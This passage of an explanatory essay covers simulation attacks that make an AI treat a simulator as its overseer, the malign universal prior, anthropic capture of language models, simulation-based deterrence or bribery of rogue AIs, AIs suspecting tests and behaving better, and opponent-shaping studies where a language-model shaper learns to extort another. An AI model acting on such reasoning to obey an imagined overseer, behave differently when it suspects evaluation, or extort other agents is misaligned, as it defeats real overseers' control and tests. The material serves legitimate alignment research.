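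He also raised a smaller concern, that the old definition relied on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Ideally, the people in the new chain would be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist. None of them would be able to tell from her surroundings that her AI would only reason about her world and never create it, and conclude that she must be one of the people responsible for working out the utility function.

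This would make the steelmaker's job harder. Its threat to Helen relies on her knowing that a powerful AI will adopt what she writes and that someone may be simulating her for that reason. A person in the chain would instead be living an ordinary life. A blackmailer in her predicted future could still make an ordinary threat, and the AI might predict that she would give in, but he would have to get past the AI defending her. She could also talk to friends and get a night's sleep before replying.

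The reader doubted that the person at the far end of the chain could both live an ordinary life and do the job. She would presumably be busy with her own problems, so it was unclear how anyone could get her opinion on what someone in the present should do. One could copy her into a virtual environment and explain the situation to the copy, but the copy would then know that she wasn't in the real world. And if her future was improbable, an AI could be good at seeking power without being able to predict what she would say.

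Christiano's answer was to ask each person only about her own future, almost as if she were telling her AI what to do next. Suppose that in one possible future the AI fails to gather resources that people will need, and years later they ask it for something it can't provide. The AI, still in the present, predicts that this future goes badly and chooses another. The people in the rejected future never have to compare their world with any other, and they don't know that their disappointment makes the AI less likely to choose it.

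Christiano didn't think this could work in its strongest form. People may grow wiser and realize that something in their past was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different past, and they will never exist. So a selfish person who suspects how the system works has a reason to say she is happy with her AI when she isn't. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is "theirs" and prefer it for that reason, which could remove the AI's incentive to gather resources for them. He thought many other ways of defining values had a worse version of this problem.

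The new definition also doesn't forbid hypothetical humans. If the people in the chain want to, they can delegate to a digital process that makes predictions about them, which would bring back the scenario with Helen at her computer.

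## Making the AI believe it is inside a simulation

The steelmaker threatened Helen, and the AI that adopted her goal never had to consider whether it was in a simulation. A simulator can also manipulate the AI directly, without threatening the real overseer or even knowing who she is. If the AI comes to believe that it is probably running inside somebody else's computer, it may conclude that whoever controls that computer is the overseer it has to please.

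In Arbital's version of the attack, a distant superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) simulates many copies of an AI on Earth. The AI on Earth receives keystrokes, infers that its programmers typed them, and does what it thinks they wanted. If it decides that it is probably one of the simulated copies, it will attribute the keystrokes to the superintelligence and do what the superintelligence wants, even though it is actually on Earth.

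The attack works by default if the local AI meets three conditions. First, it has to think of itself as a physical system somewhere in the universe and ask what causes its inputs, which Arbital calls "naturalized induction." Second, it has to expect that distant superintelligences care what happens in our part of the universe and take into account that others predict their choices. Third, its goal has to refer to something, such as "the programmers," that it could identify differently if its beliefs about its surroundings changed. An AI that models its programmers and speculates about alien life might meet all three conditions, while a spam filter meets none.

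The superintelligence can't reach Earth, so all the harm comes from the local AI's own model of it. The superintelligence would rather have the local AI expect the simulations without actually running them, but running them might still be worthwhile, because a modest amount of computing could give it control over everything that an AI on Earth might later reach.

### How many copies it takes

Suppose Arthur, the approval-directed AI, knows that a simulator is running $N$ copies of him with the same memories and inputs as the real one. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of these $N+1$ Arthurs, his probability of being simulated is

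$$s = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is one half for a single copy and 99.9% for 999 copies.

Arthur, an AI, has to choose between actions A and B. Hugh, his real overseer, would rate A at 1 and B at 0. In the simulations, the simulator poses as Hugh and reverses these ratings. If Arthur assigns probability $s$ to being in a simulation, his expected rating is $1-s$ for A and $s$ for B, so he switches to B when $s$ is above one half. Two simulated copies are enough to make him switch if he thinks he is equally likely to be the real Arthur or either copy.

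More generally, let $d$ be how much higher the real overseer rates A than B, and let $D$ be how much higher the simulator rates B than A. Arthur switches when $sD > (1-s)d$, or

$$s > \frac{d}{d+D}.$$

A simulator can make this threshold very low by threatening a large loss. If it rates A at −98 instead of 0, $D$ is 99, and Arthur switches when he thinks there is more than a 1% chance that he is simulated, so he can be almost sure that he is on Earth with Hugh and still do what the simulator wants.

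Ratings from 0 to 1, like the ones Christiano suggested, rule out a −98. On that scale $D$ is at most 1, so if Hugh rates A at 1 and B at 0, Arthur will keep choosing A until he thinks he is more likely simulated than not. The bounded scale gives less protection when Hugh's preference is weaker. If Hugh would rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, Arthur switches to B once he thinks the probability that he is simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%.

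The formula for $s$ assumes that Arthur knows the copies exist. Suppose he instead thinks there is a 1% chance that a simulator exists, in which case it runs a million copies of him. He might reason that he is almost certainly a copy if the simulator exists and certainly not if it doesn't, which gives him about a 1% chance of being simulated. Or he might weight every Arthur who could exist by the probability of that Arthur's scenario. Because there would be a million copies, he then becomes about 99.99% sure that he is simulated. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and an AI's designer could easily build one in without noticing.

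### Caring only about the unsimulated world

Arthur switches because he wants a high rating from whoever is rating him. Suppose he instead wants trees in the unsimulated world, and that the real Arthur would plant a thousand trees by choosing A and none by choosing B. A simulated Arthur can't plant real trees, so the expected number of real trees is $1{,}000(1-s)$ for A and zero for B, where $s$ is the probability he assigns to being simulated. Even if he is 99.999% sure that he is simulated, A is better by a hundredth of a tree. His belief reduces the expected benefit of choosing A but doesn't change which choice is better.

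Threats from the simulator don't change this either, because it would carry them out inside the simulation, where trees don't count. To influence him, it would have to offer something outside the simulation, such as planting real trees whenever a copy chooses B.

An AI could also aim to please only the Hugh who exists outside any simulation, but its designers would have to build this distinction into it. If Arthur learns who Hugh is from his inputs, a simulated Arthur learns it from simulated inputs, and may take "the real Hugh" to mean the simulated Hugh he has met.

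### Is the belief a mistake?

Arbital credits Christiano with noticing this security problem. In the discussion, he asked that it not be named after him, partly because he thought the issue had been clear to many people before he wrote about it. He favoured thinking about strange failures, but didn't think AI researchers should focus on them until they had dealt with the most pressing ordinary ones.

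One participant in that discussion distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct each one. This limits the total damage only if a few errors can't do much harm, which is difficult to guarantee. The errors might occur in every prediction system at once and continue until a human steps in. The participant thought that many less exotic problems impose the same engineering constraint.

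In the strong form, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and might make tens of thousands of errors. The participant called this a failure of learning, because the AI should have noticed the pattern after wrongly predicting a simulation a hundred times.

A standard result in learning theory gives a much smaller number of errors. Suppose an AI divides its belief among several hypotheses, always follows the prediction with the most weight behind it, and discards every hypothesis that turns out wrong. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the AI can make at most

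$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

mistakes, since any more would leave less weight than the true hypothesis has by itself. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is simulated gives the alternative a weight of 0.00001. The bound is then about 16.6, so the AI makes no more than 16 mistakes.

The bound assumes that the AI follows the majority, but Arthur follows the expected rating. Suppose he has 99,999 simulation hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.00001. Under each one, his world looks exactly like reality until a particular decision, different for each hypothesis, when the simulator will punish him if he chooses A. At his first decision, the chance of punishment is only 1 in 100,000, but if the threatened loss is more than 100,000 times what is normally at stake, he chooses B to be safe. Nothing happens, and he discards one hypothesis and faces nearly the same problem at his next decision. He can make 99,999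 mistakes this way, even though he thinks punishment is unlikely each time until only a few hypotheses remain.

The bound also counts only mistakes the AI finds out about. Under counterfactual oversight with Christiano's coin, a human gives feedback on one decision in 100,000. If Arthur needs 16 corrections, he might make about 1.6 million mistakes before receiving them all.

Another participant questioned whether the AI's belief that it is in a simulation would be false. Suppose the AI will give in only if it correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it. They then have a reason to run those copies, which takes very little compute if the AI hasn't yet begun to improve itself. Bluffing would take slightly less, but it wouldn't work on an AI that can detect a bluff, so they would have to run the copies. The belief would then be true, and a safeguard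 that only removes false beliefs wouldn't remove it.

This also undermines the learning argument. The simulator can copy the corrections along with everything else, so a simulated Arthur also hears from Hugh that he was wrong to suspect a simulation. The real Arthur then learns nothing from such a correction, because he would have received it whether or not he was in a simulation.

The participant who spoke of a failure of learning blamed the rule that gives every copy equal weight, and thought that calling the resulting belief "true" or "false" assumed too much philosophy. An AI doesn't have to use that rule. AIXI, a theoretical ideal learning agent, competes with every possible predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. People might disagree about whether AIXI would end up 50% or 99.999% sure that it was simulated, but the participant thought everyone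 could agree on an upper limit with more than twenty nines after the decimal point. By the halving bound, even an AI that confident would make fewer than a hundred mistakes, as long as it learned of its errors and followed the majority. So the participants disagreed mainly about whether feedback can count as evidence against a simulation, which depends on how the AI weighs hypotheses that fit all its data equally well.

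### Simulators inside a hypothesis

AIXI weighs its hypotheses by the universal prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. The hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the data so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a very good predictor. Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings inside some of these programs might take control of the predictions.

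A short program can describe a universe with simple laws of physics, and such a universe may produce intelligent life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that restates the argument, mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching cells on a grid lead to very rich patterns. The program makes predictions by reading out data from somewhere inside the universe. Inhabitants who suspect this can arrange for the data to match whatever an important predictor elsewhere is trying to predict, such as the images from a camera on Earth. Their universe gains weight as a hypothesis each time the camera's images match the data. When somebody is about to make a big decision based on the next prediction, the inhabitants send a false one that serves their own ends.

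This can happen without anyone building a simulation in our universe. The would-be manipulators are part of a hypothesis that the predictor is considering, and their influence depends on how short their program is, not on how many copies of the AI they run.

Christiano later told the story from the manipulators' point of view, in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an essay by Michael Cohen that disputes the argument. He imagined that our descendants discover that a tiny abstract computer, a Turing machine with 22 states, generates all of physics. This makes them suspect that they live in someone's universal prior, so they spend a small part of their resources on trying to break out. They could even make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would penalize their hypothesis by only about 7 bits, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. They simulate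 other civilizations to find out which predictions matter. They then write their chosen data wherever a program might read it, using particle collisions of unprecedented energy, clumps of matter the size of stars, or vast numbers of cameras, but they never learn whether any of this worked.

Cohen objected that these people can't know where to write. The rules that decide what a Turing machine outputs are separate from the rules that run the world inside it, and the inhabitants see only the effects of the rules that run their world. His example has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, about $10^{38}$, and nothing the inhabitants observe favours one over another. A beacon that looks important to them is no more likely to reach the output than anything else.

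Christiano replied that they can ignore the output rules they can't influence and try to satisfy many of the others at once. He also pointed out that very few rules would read out the images from one particular camera on Earth. The honest hypothesis needs such a rule too, and whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make it easy to find. He thought a civilization that was trying would do much better.

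In their later article on imitation learning, Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to an AI that predicts what a human would do. They say that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build. Their main objection is that a simpler hypothesis is always available. In the manipulation hypothesis, the manipulators pick our world to copy from among all the important worlds they could exploit. The simpler hypothesis leaves them out and treats the data as a random draw from those same worlds. Both hypotheses have to specify which world came up and where in it the data comes from, but the first also has to explain why a civilization would take on a demanding project whose success it could never check. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect a good predictor to prefer the simpler one. Otherwise, they argue, we should also believe that such a manipulator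 has been feeding each of us a lifetime of observations.

The disagreement is over whether a program can define "an important world that somebody could exploit" in fewer bits than it takes to describe a universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves. In Christiano's story, the program can leave out much of the description because intelligent beings fill in the details. Cohen and Hutter think that steering the beings towards this odd project takes at least as many bits as this saves. Neither side has calculated the two lengths, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

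The inhabitants also have to understand the predictor without enough computing power to run it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses whether there is such a gap between using a prior and understanding it well enough to control it. One commenter thought such gaps are common, since some algorithms for a given problem are nearly always far more efficient than others.

A cautious imitator might not need to decide whether it is in a simulation. Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes an imitator that asks the human for help whenever plausible models disagree about what she would do. A manipulator's false prediction would then make the imitator ask her instead of acting. But if 99,999 plausible hypotheses each depart from reality at a different decision, it might have to ask 99,999 times.

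### Language models and their cameras

Nobody can run the universal prior, and a language model might never consider hypotheses this strange. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) discusses what could happen if it did. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will show, where the cameras are the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. People use the model by giving it some text and asking what would come next if that text really appeared. For example, they might give it the first page of a research report and have it predict the rest.

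If the model infers that its training data came from a simulation, it may predict that the simulators will suddenly change the world. A hostile future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the model, and could then make it predict nearly anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture." It could occur because the model assigns a high probability to being in a simulation from the start, or because its users ask about something so improbable that the model raises that probability.

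Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to its data being simulated. A user gives it a news report of an astonishing coincidence that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in the real world. Simulators like to arrange such coincidences, so the chance in a simulation is one in a hundred. The probability that the data is simulated and the coincidence occurs is then about $10^{-8}$, while the probability that the data is real and the coincidence occurs is about $10^{-9}$. The model now assigns a probability of about 91% to being in a simulation, and continues the report accordingly.

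Whether a simulation can mislead the model depends on what the model thinks its cameras are. If it has a specific and correct idea of the physical process that collects its data, it has no reason to predict what a simulated camera would show, because that would be a different camera. If it has to infer where its data comes from, simulated cameras are among the possibilities. The difference is like that between an Arthur who wants to please one particular Hugh and an Arthur who wants to please whoever is rating him.

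Hubinger and colleagues suggest careful prompting as a remedy for many other dangers of predictive models, but not for this one, because anything users put in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. Users can only keep their prompts plausible, which makes the model less useful. A model might never consider the simulation hypothesis, since it can do well in training without it. But if training produces a very general method of searching for explanations, that search will find the hypothesis. The model might also consider the hypothesis and dismiss it on principle, as someone might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be difficult to get a pure predictor to do this, because it seems to require something more like an agent, which they hoped to avoid. They conclude that being confident of a solution will probably require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

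### Deterring a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007, before anyone had described the attack in its general form, that people could use the same technique to protect themselves. People who succeed in building a friendly AI could have it simulate the hostile AIs that others might have built. An AI that had just escaped human control would then have to consider that it might be in a simulation meant to deter it from doing harm.

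Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described something similar for humans in 2004. Elga's Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, in an identical room, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. With one duplicate, Dr. Evil has a one-half chance of being it, which is far more than enough to justify surrendering if torture is much worse than surrender. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself wouldn't give in.

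Nelson thought his own scheme would probably fail, and listed some of the ways it could. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, though it might later change its mind and recreate a world for people to live in. Its programmers, or evolution if it arose that way, might have made it assume that its world is real. It might create many simulated copies of itself, presumably so that most AIs in its position would be in simulations it controlled. Like the Arthur who plants trees, it might care only about things outside any simulation, or it might have a basic aim of never letting anyone manipulate it. Nelson still thought the scheme might be worth trying, because so much was at stake and the chance of success wasn't negligible.

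Before looking at the outside world, an AI could also change itself to ignore all such threats. The simulators would see this change in their simulation and realize that punishing the AI would achieve nothing.

### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaced the punishment with a reward. Suppose humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of civilizations that are about to build powerful AI, detailed enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over its world. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the humans in peace on their planet, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe.

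An AI that has really taken over Earth can't tell whether it will get this reward. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing the humans costs it one planet if it is real and earns it ten if it is simulated. It should therefore spare them if

$$10s > 1-s,$$

which is true when $s$ is above 1/11. For example, if half of all civilizations succeed in building friendly AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a failure, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. The AI's chance of being simulated is then two thirds. Unlike the simulator who threatened Arthur, Matolcsi's simulators can move an AI that cares only about the real world, because they pay it there.

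Matolcsi would reward the AI only if, before it became smart enough to test whether it was in a simulation, it modified itself never to harm the humans. That commitment would already be in place if the AI later settled so much of the universe that nobody could plausibly be simulating it all.

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had argued that simulation arguments wouldn't make a superintelligence spare us. On one interpretation of quantum physics, history constantly splits into branches, and people in the branches that go well could offer resources in exchange for mercy in the others. Soares doubted that humanity's chance of success was high enough for such a bargain. If success takes 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in $4 \times 10^{22}$ goes well, and everything the survivors have would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for the people in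 the other branches. Matolcsi didn't believe the odds were anywhere near that bad. He also argued that the branches could have split two hundred years ago, when much more was still undecided.

Soares also expected the survivors to have trouble guessing what an AI in another branch wanted, since it might prefer gold obelisks to paperclips. Matolcsi thought the simulations avoided this problem because the simulators reward the AIs in their own simulations, whose goals they can find out. They don't have to identify the AI that took over Earth, as long as that AI can't tell that it isn't one of the simulated ones.

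A critic of the proposal then questioned whether the AI would really be unable to tell that it wasn't in a simulation. Physics produces only certain AIs, and the simulators don't know which, so they would have to choose from an enormous range of plausible ones. If only one in a billion of these really arises somewhere, nearly all the simulations are wasted on AIs that never exist outside them. An AI on Earth might therefore be confident that it is real. The reply was that the AI doesn't know which AIs physics produces either. It can observe the strength of gravity and the name of its inventor, but if it can't tell whether such details are more typical of real worlds than of simulated ones, they give it no reason to change its estimate of whether it is simulated. A young AI may well be in this position. It is less clear that a much smarter one would be, which is why the timing of the commitment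 matters so much.

Even if the bargain works, people lose the use of every planet that the simulators give away. Soares thought the survivors might have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi conceded that the deal is bad for people who simply want as much value as possible in the universe, but thought that enough others would make the deal because they don't want their friends and their friends' children to die.

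Matolcsi also denied threatening anyone. An AI that refuses the deal might still get a server to run on, and a paperclip maximizer would probably be glad that the simulators had created its copies. An AI that cared mainly about its own survival might not be. For such an AI, he suggested making its chance of staying switched on depend on how well it treats people, with at most a 25% chance if it doesn't cooperate at all. By Christiano's test, that offer looks more like a threat, since the copies that face being switched off exist only because the simulators expected the AI to respond to that prospect.

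### Suspecting a test

Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and take the simulations seriously. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests whether it is kind to humans, and that this simulation may itself be inside others.

An AI can have more ordinary reasons to suspect a test. If a developer writes fictional emails for an invented company and asks an AI to run it, the AI may notice that the emails are oddly convenient and behave better as a result. Like Arthur, it is acting on a belief that the people in front of it aren't the ones who matter. But this only partly resembles the simulation attack. The AI infers the test from clues in the scenario, so a better scenario can remove the suspicion, whereas Arthur's suspicion comes from counting copies and would survive a perfect imitation of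 Hugh. The developer also exists, will read the results, and may retrain the AI because of them, so the AI has a reason to behave well without modeling a distant mind. Finally, the developer wants to know what the AI does when it thinks the emails are real, so suspicion spoils her test, whereas Matolcsi's simulators and the distant superintelligence depend on it.

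## Extorting a system that learns from consequences

The rival with the worthless bonds could also extort the trading system without relying on anyone's predictions. Suppose the system learns from results, and the rival sets a small fire in the overseer's warehouse whenever it declines to buy his bonds. He makes no threat, and neither the system nor the overseer needs to know that he exists. After enough fires, the system has good statistical evidence that losses follow when it declines the bonds, so it buys them.

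Christiano called this "implicit extortion" in his 2018 essay of that name. Unlike the steelmaker who threatened Helen, the manipulator has to carry out some punishments, because the target can learn only from them.

In Christiano's most blatant example, the manipulator asks for 100 dollars every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day he isn't paid. A person would recognize this as extortion. A reinforcement learning system, which tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring high rewards, might learn only that paying works best. Other cases would fool people too. If a manipulator runs a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product, the company may be unable to tell the campaign from customers disliking the changes. Any organization that drops a practice because it has always gone badly, without knowing why, can be manipulated this way.

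### What the punishments cost

A learning system usually keeps experimenting after it has found an action that works, in case something else works better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of occasions on which it experiments by refusing to pay. The manipulator collects $g$ when the target pays and spends $k$ on punishment when it refuses, so he makes a profit if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g > \varepsilon\,k.$$

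This is the ordinary condition for a profitable threat, $p > k/(g+k)$, where the probability of complying is $p = 1-\varepsilon$.

Christiano supposes that the manipulator demands 100 dollars ten times, that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and that a punishment costs the manipulator 500 dollars and the target 150. The target pays nine times and refuses once. The manipulator collects 900 dollars, spends 500 on the punishment, and keeps 400. The target learns that refusing costs 150 dollars and paying costs 100, so it keeps paying. With these costs, the manipulator makes money as long as the target refuses less than one time in six. Christiano chose 0.1 as a cautiously high figure, since few systems can safely try something crazy on a tenth of their important decisions. At 0.01, a hundred demands would bring in 9,900 dollars and require one 500-dollar punishment.

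Christiano also gives the rule of thumb that extortion is profitable when the product of "payment efficiency" and "destructive efficiency" is greater than $\varepsilon$. Payment efficiency is the manipulator's gain from a payment divided by the target's loss, $g/c$. Destructive efficiency is the harm a punishment does to the target divided by the manipulator's loss from carrying it out, $h/k$. In his example, the product is $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$, which suggests that extortion would be profitable even if the target refused 29% of the time. Under the exact condition, it stops being profitable when the target refuses about 17% of the time.

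Most of the gap comes from excessive punishment. The manipulator does 150 dollars of damage to enforce a demand for 100. Like Alice with her button, he could scale the threat down, here by punishing only slightly more than two thirds of refusals. A refusal would then cost him about 333 dollars on average, or $kc/h$ in symbols, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{g}{c}\cdot\frac{h}{k} > \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

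This raises the limit to about 23%. The remaining gap comes from the $1-\varepsilon$, which reflects the payments the manipulator misses when the target refuses. It makes little difference if refusals are rare. So the rule of thumb is accurate when the target seldom experiments and the manipulator punishes no more than he needs to.

Christiano thinks it isn't unusual for destructive efficiency to be above 1. If a 500-dollar cyberattack did 5,000 dollars of damage, the manipulator would need to attack after slightly more than one refusal in fifty, at an average cost of about 10 dollars per refusal. The manipulator would make a small profit even if the target refused nine times out of ten, as long as the target learned correctly from such rare losses.

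### From reward to punishment

These figures apply to a target that has already learned to pay. At first, the target may refuse nine demands out of ten. Ten demands would then bring the manipulator 100 dollars and cost him 4,500 dollars in punishments, a net loss of 4,400 dollars. At a later profit of 400 dollars for every ten demands, he would need 110 demands to recover that loss.

The extortionist can avoid most of this expense by starting with rewards. In Christiano's example, the extortionist pays the target 20 dollars whenever it sends him 10. Once the target sends the money regularly, he gradually lowers the reward towards 10 dollars, leaving it a small profit to strengthen the habit. He then introduces a penalty for not sending the money and increases it as he phases out the rest of the reward.

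For instance, the target might at first gain 10 dollars a day by sending the money and nothing by keeping it. By the end, it might lose 10 dollars a day by sending the money and 20 by keeping it. Sending the money is 10 dollars better in both cases, so a system that only compares its actions has the same incentive to send it, even though it now loses 10 dollars a day instead of gaining 10. The manipulator has hardly had to punish anyone, because the target was already complying when the penalties began.

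### Why the target keeps paying

The target could end the extortion by refusing often enough. If it refused a quarter of the demands in Christiano's example, the manipulator would lose money and eventually have to stop. Until then, the target would lose an average of $112.50 per demand, compared with $105 when it refused only a tenth. A system that adjusts its behaviour to recent results would therefore go back to paying before the benefits of refusing appeared. Christiano argues that, for this reason, ordinary reinforcement learning can't solve the problem.

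Planning ahead doesn't necessarily protect a system from extortion. A model-based learner first learns a model of what its actions lead to, then uses it to choose among them. It would learn that refusing leads to cyberattacks, and would give in to avoid them. The model correctly predicts that attacks follow refusals, but it omits the fact that the manipulator attacks only because the target responds to attacks.

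Policy-level decision theories, which choose a rule by the consequences of being the sort of agent that adopts it, can take that fact into account. Such an agent might refuse an open demand because giving in would make it worth extorting. But it has to know it is being extorted. If it mistakes the smear campaigns for its customers' honest opinions, it won't connect the complaints to its willingness to give in, and it will stop changing its product. Christiano concluded that there is no simple decision-theoretic remedy.

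A commenter on the essay argued that the problem arises because basic reinforcement learning doesn't separate agents from the rest of the environment, so it learns about a threatener the same way it learns about rain. The reply was that "agent" isn't a natural category, since everything is made of atoms. A system that ignored every pattern it didn't understand would also be at a large disadvantage to a competitor that used such patterns, because much useful knowledge about the world comes from experiments whose results nobody can fully explain.

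Vindictiveness gives people some protection from extortion. Someone who would rather lose $150 than give an extorter $100 is a bad target, even if she has never thought about decision theory. Designers could reward a learning system for the same attitude, but it would still need a way to tell when to be vindictive.

Evolution has no such protection, but few manipulators can plan over enough generations to exploit it. Christiano gives the treatment of bacteria as an exception. When a few bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors make an extra effort to wipe them out with another, which would be impractical if resistance were common. This punishes resistance while it is still rare, much as the manipulator punishes the occasional refusal, and it works because doctors can plan over many bacterial generations.

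### Extortion in a repeated game

Six years before Christiano's essay, *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed mathematically how one player can extort another who adapts. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The game repeats indefinitely.

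One player, the extorter, decides whether to cooperate by looking only at the previous round. For example, she might use these probabilities:

| Previous round | Extorter's points | Learner's points | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

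Over a long game, the extorter changes from cooperating to defecting about as often as she changes back. So if we take her chance of cooperating next, and subtract 1 if she has just cooperated, the result must average zero. The probabilities in the table make this number equal to

$$\frac{1}{26}\bigl[(x-1) - 3(y-1)\bigr]$$

after every round, where $x$ is the extorter's score in the round and $y$ is the learner's. After both cooperate, for instance, the number is $11/13 - 1 = -4/26$, and the bracket is $2 - 6 = -4$. Since the number averages zero, so does the bracket. Whatever the learner does, the extorter's average score above 1 will therefore be three times his. Press and Dyson call this ratio the extortion factor. They proved the result using determinants, which is why they named these strategies "zero-determinant" strategies.

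The learner can raise his own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much. His best reply is to cooperate in every round. She then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so the learner averages $3 \times 7/11$, or about 1.91 points. She gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, for an average of about 3.73. If he always defected, they would both average 1.

Press and Dyson tested this on simulated learners that took small steps in whatever direction improved their score. With an extortion factor of 5, all the learners they tried ended up giving the extorter the maximum of 3.94 points and getting 1.59 themselves, though Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens. They also found that a larger factor gives the learner less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 4.33, but the learner's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting.

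Against a player who only adapts, the extorter can fix her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, go to lunch. A player who realizes that she might change her strategy can instead hold out for a better deal. This hurts both of them, and it is futile if her strategy really is fixed. But if she expects him to accept only equal shares, her best choice may be an extortion factor of 1, as in tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and lets both players earn 3 points a round. The learner therefore loses about 1.1 points a round because she expects him to give in. This makes it extortion by Christiano's test, even though he does better than if both always defected.

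Extorters do badly against each other. After a round in which both defect, neither will ever cooperate again, and both get a payoff of 1 in every round from then on. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that extortion strategies therefore can't last in an evolving population. Extorters could survive if they recognized each other, but only until their opponents evolved ways to defeat that recognition. This is less reassuring in the case of an AI that faces a single manipulator, since he doesn't have to compete with copies of himself.

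### Programs that learn to extort

A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested testing whether extortion would emerge between simple learning programs. Researchers have since run similar experiments under the name "opponent shaping," which means choosing moves to influence how the other player learns.

In an early example, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trained a program, the shaper, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a "naive learner," which improves its own score as if its opponent would never change. They played 100 games in a row, and after each one the learner adjusted its policy slightly and the shaper chose a new one. Training rewarded the shaper for its total score over all 100 games, so it could benefit from giving up points early if this made the learner more useful to it later.

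In this version, mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 against each other. Against a naive learner, the shaper averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. This resembles Christiano's manipulator, who establishes the habit before exploiting it.

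The learner scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy can't push a player who replies well below that score, so the shaper must also have exploited the learner's slowness. Lu and colleagues checked this with a second opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and calculate a nearly ideal reply. The shaper still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to Press and Dyson's. To their knowledge, no learning algorithm had discovered this kind of extortion before. Learning faster therefore limits the damage, but a target that always makes the best reply to the current policy can still be extorted.

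The shaper could read its opponent's policy directly, which is an unrealistic advantage. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their program, DUOS, sees only the moves and its own payoffs while it plays. They trained a network to find a learning rule that would earn DUOS as much as possible over a long series of games, rather than writing the rule by hand. The series was 50 games of 20 rounds each, with Press and Dyson's payoffs.

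Both players cooperated about half the time at first. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Those rates imply about 4.4 points a round for DUOS and 0.6 for the learner, which again could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Lee and colleagues then replayed the series with DUOS using its final policy from the first game, and the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. So the final policy couldn't have produced the cooperation it exploited without the earlier, changing policies.

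DUOS didn't manage this in a more complicated game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. Its rule there turned out to be ordinary reinforcement learning and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of rule they allowed in this game was too restrictive.

### Language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) is, by its own account, the first such study with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. A prompt described the game and its payoffs, and each model replied with a single symbol for its move. The naive learner also saw the previous round's moves, and its weights changed after every 20 rounds to increase its score. The shaper saw those moves and a running count of earlier outcomes. Its weights changed only after five of these 20-round episodes, so its training could take into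 account how the naive learner had changed in the meantime.

When two naive learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they settled into mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 a round and the naive learner earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally cut it further until it was taking almost everything. Models that started out more inclined to defect needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them, but they ended up hardly better off, earning 0.07 or less in a separate set of runs.

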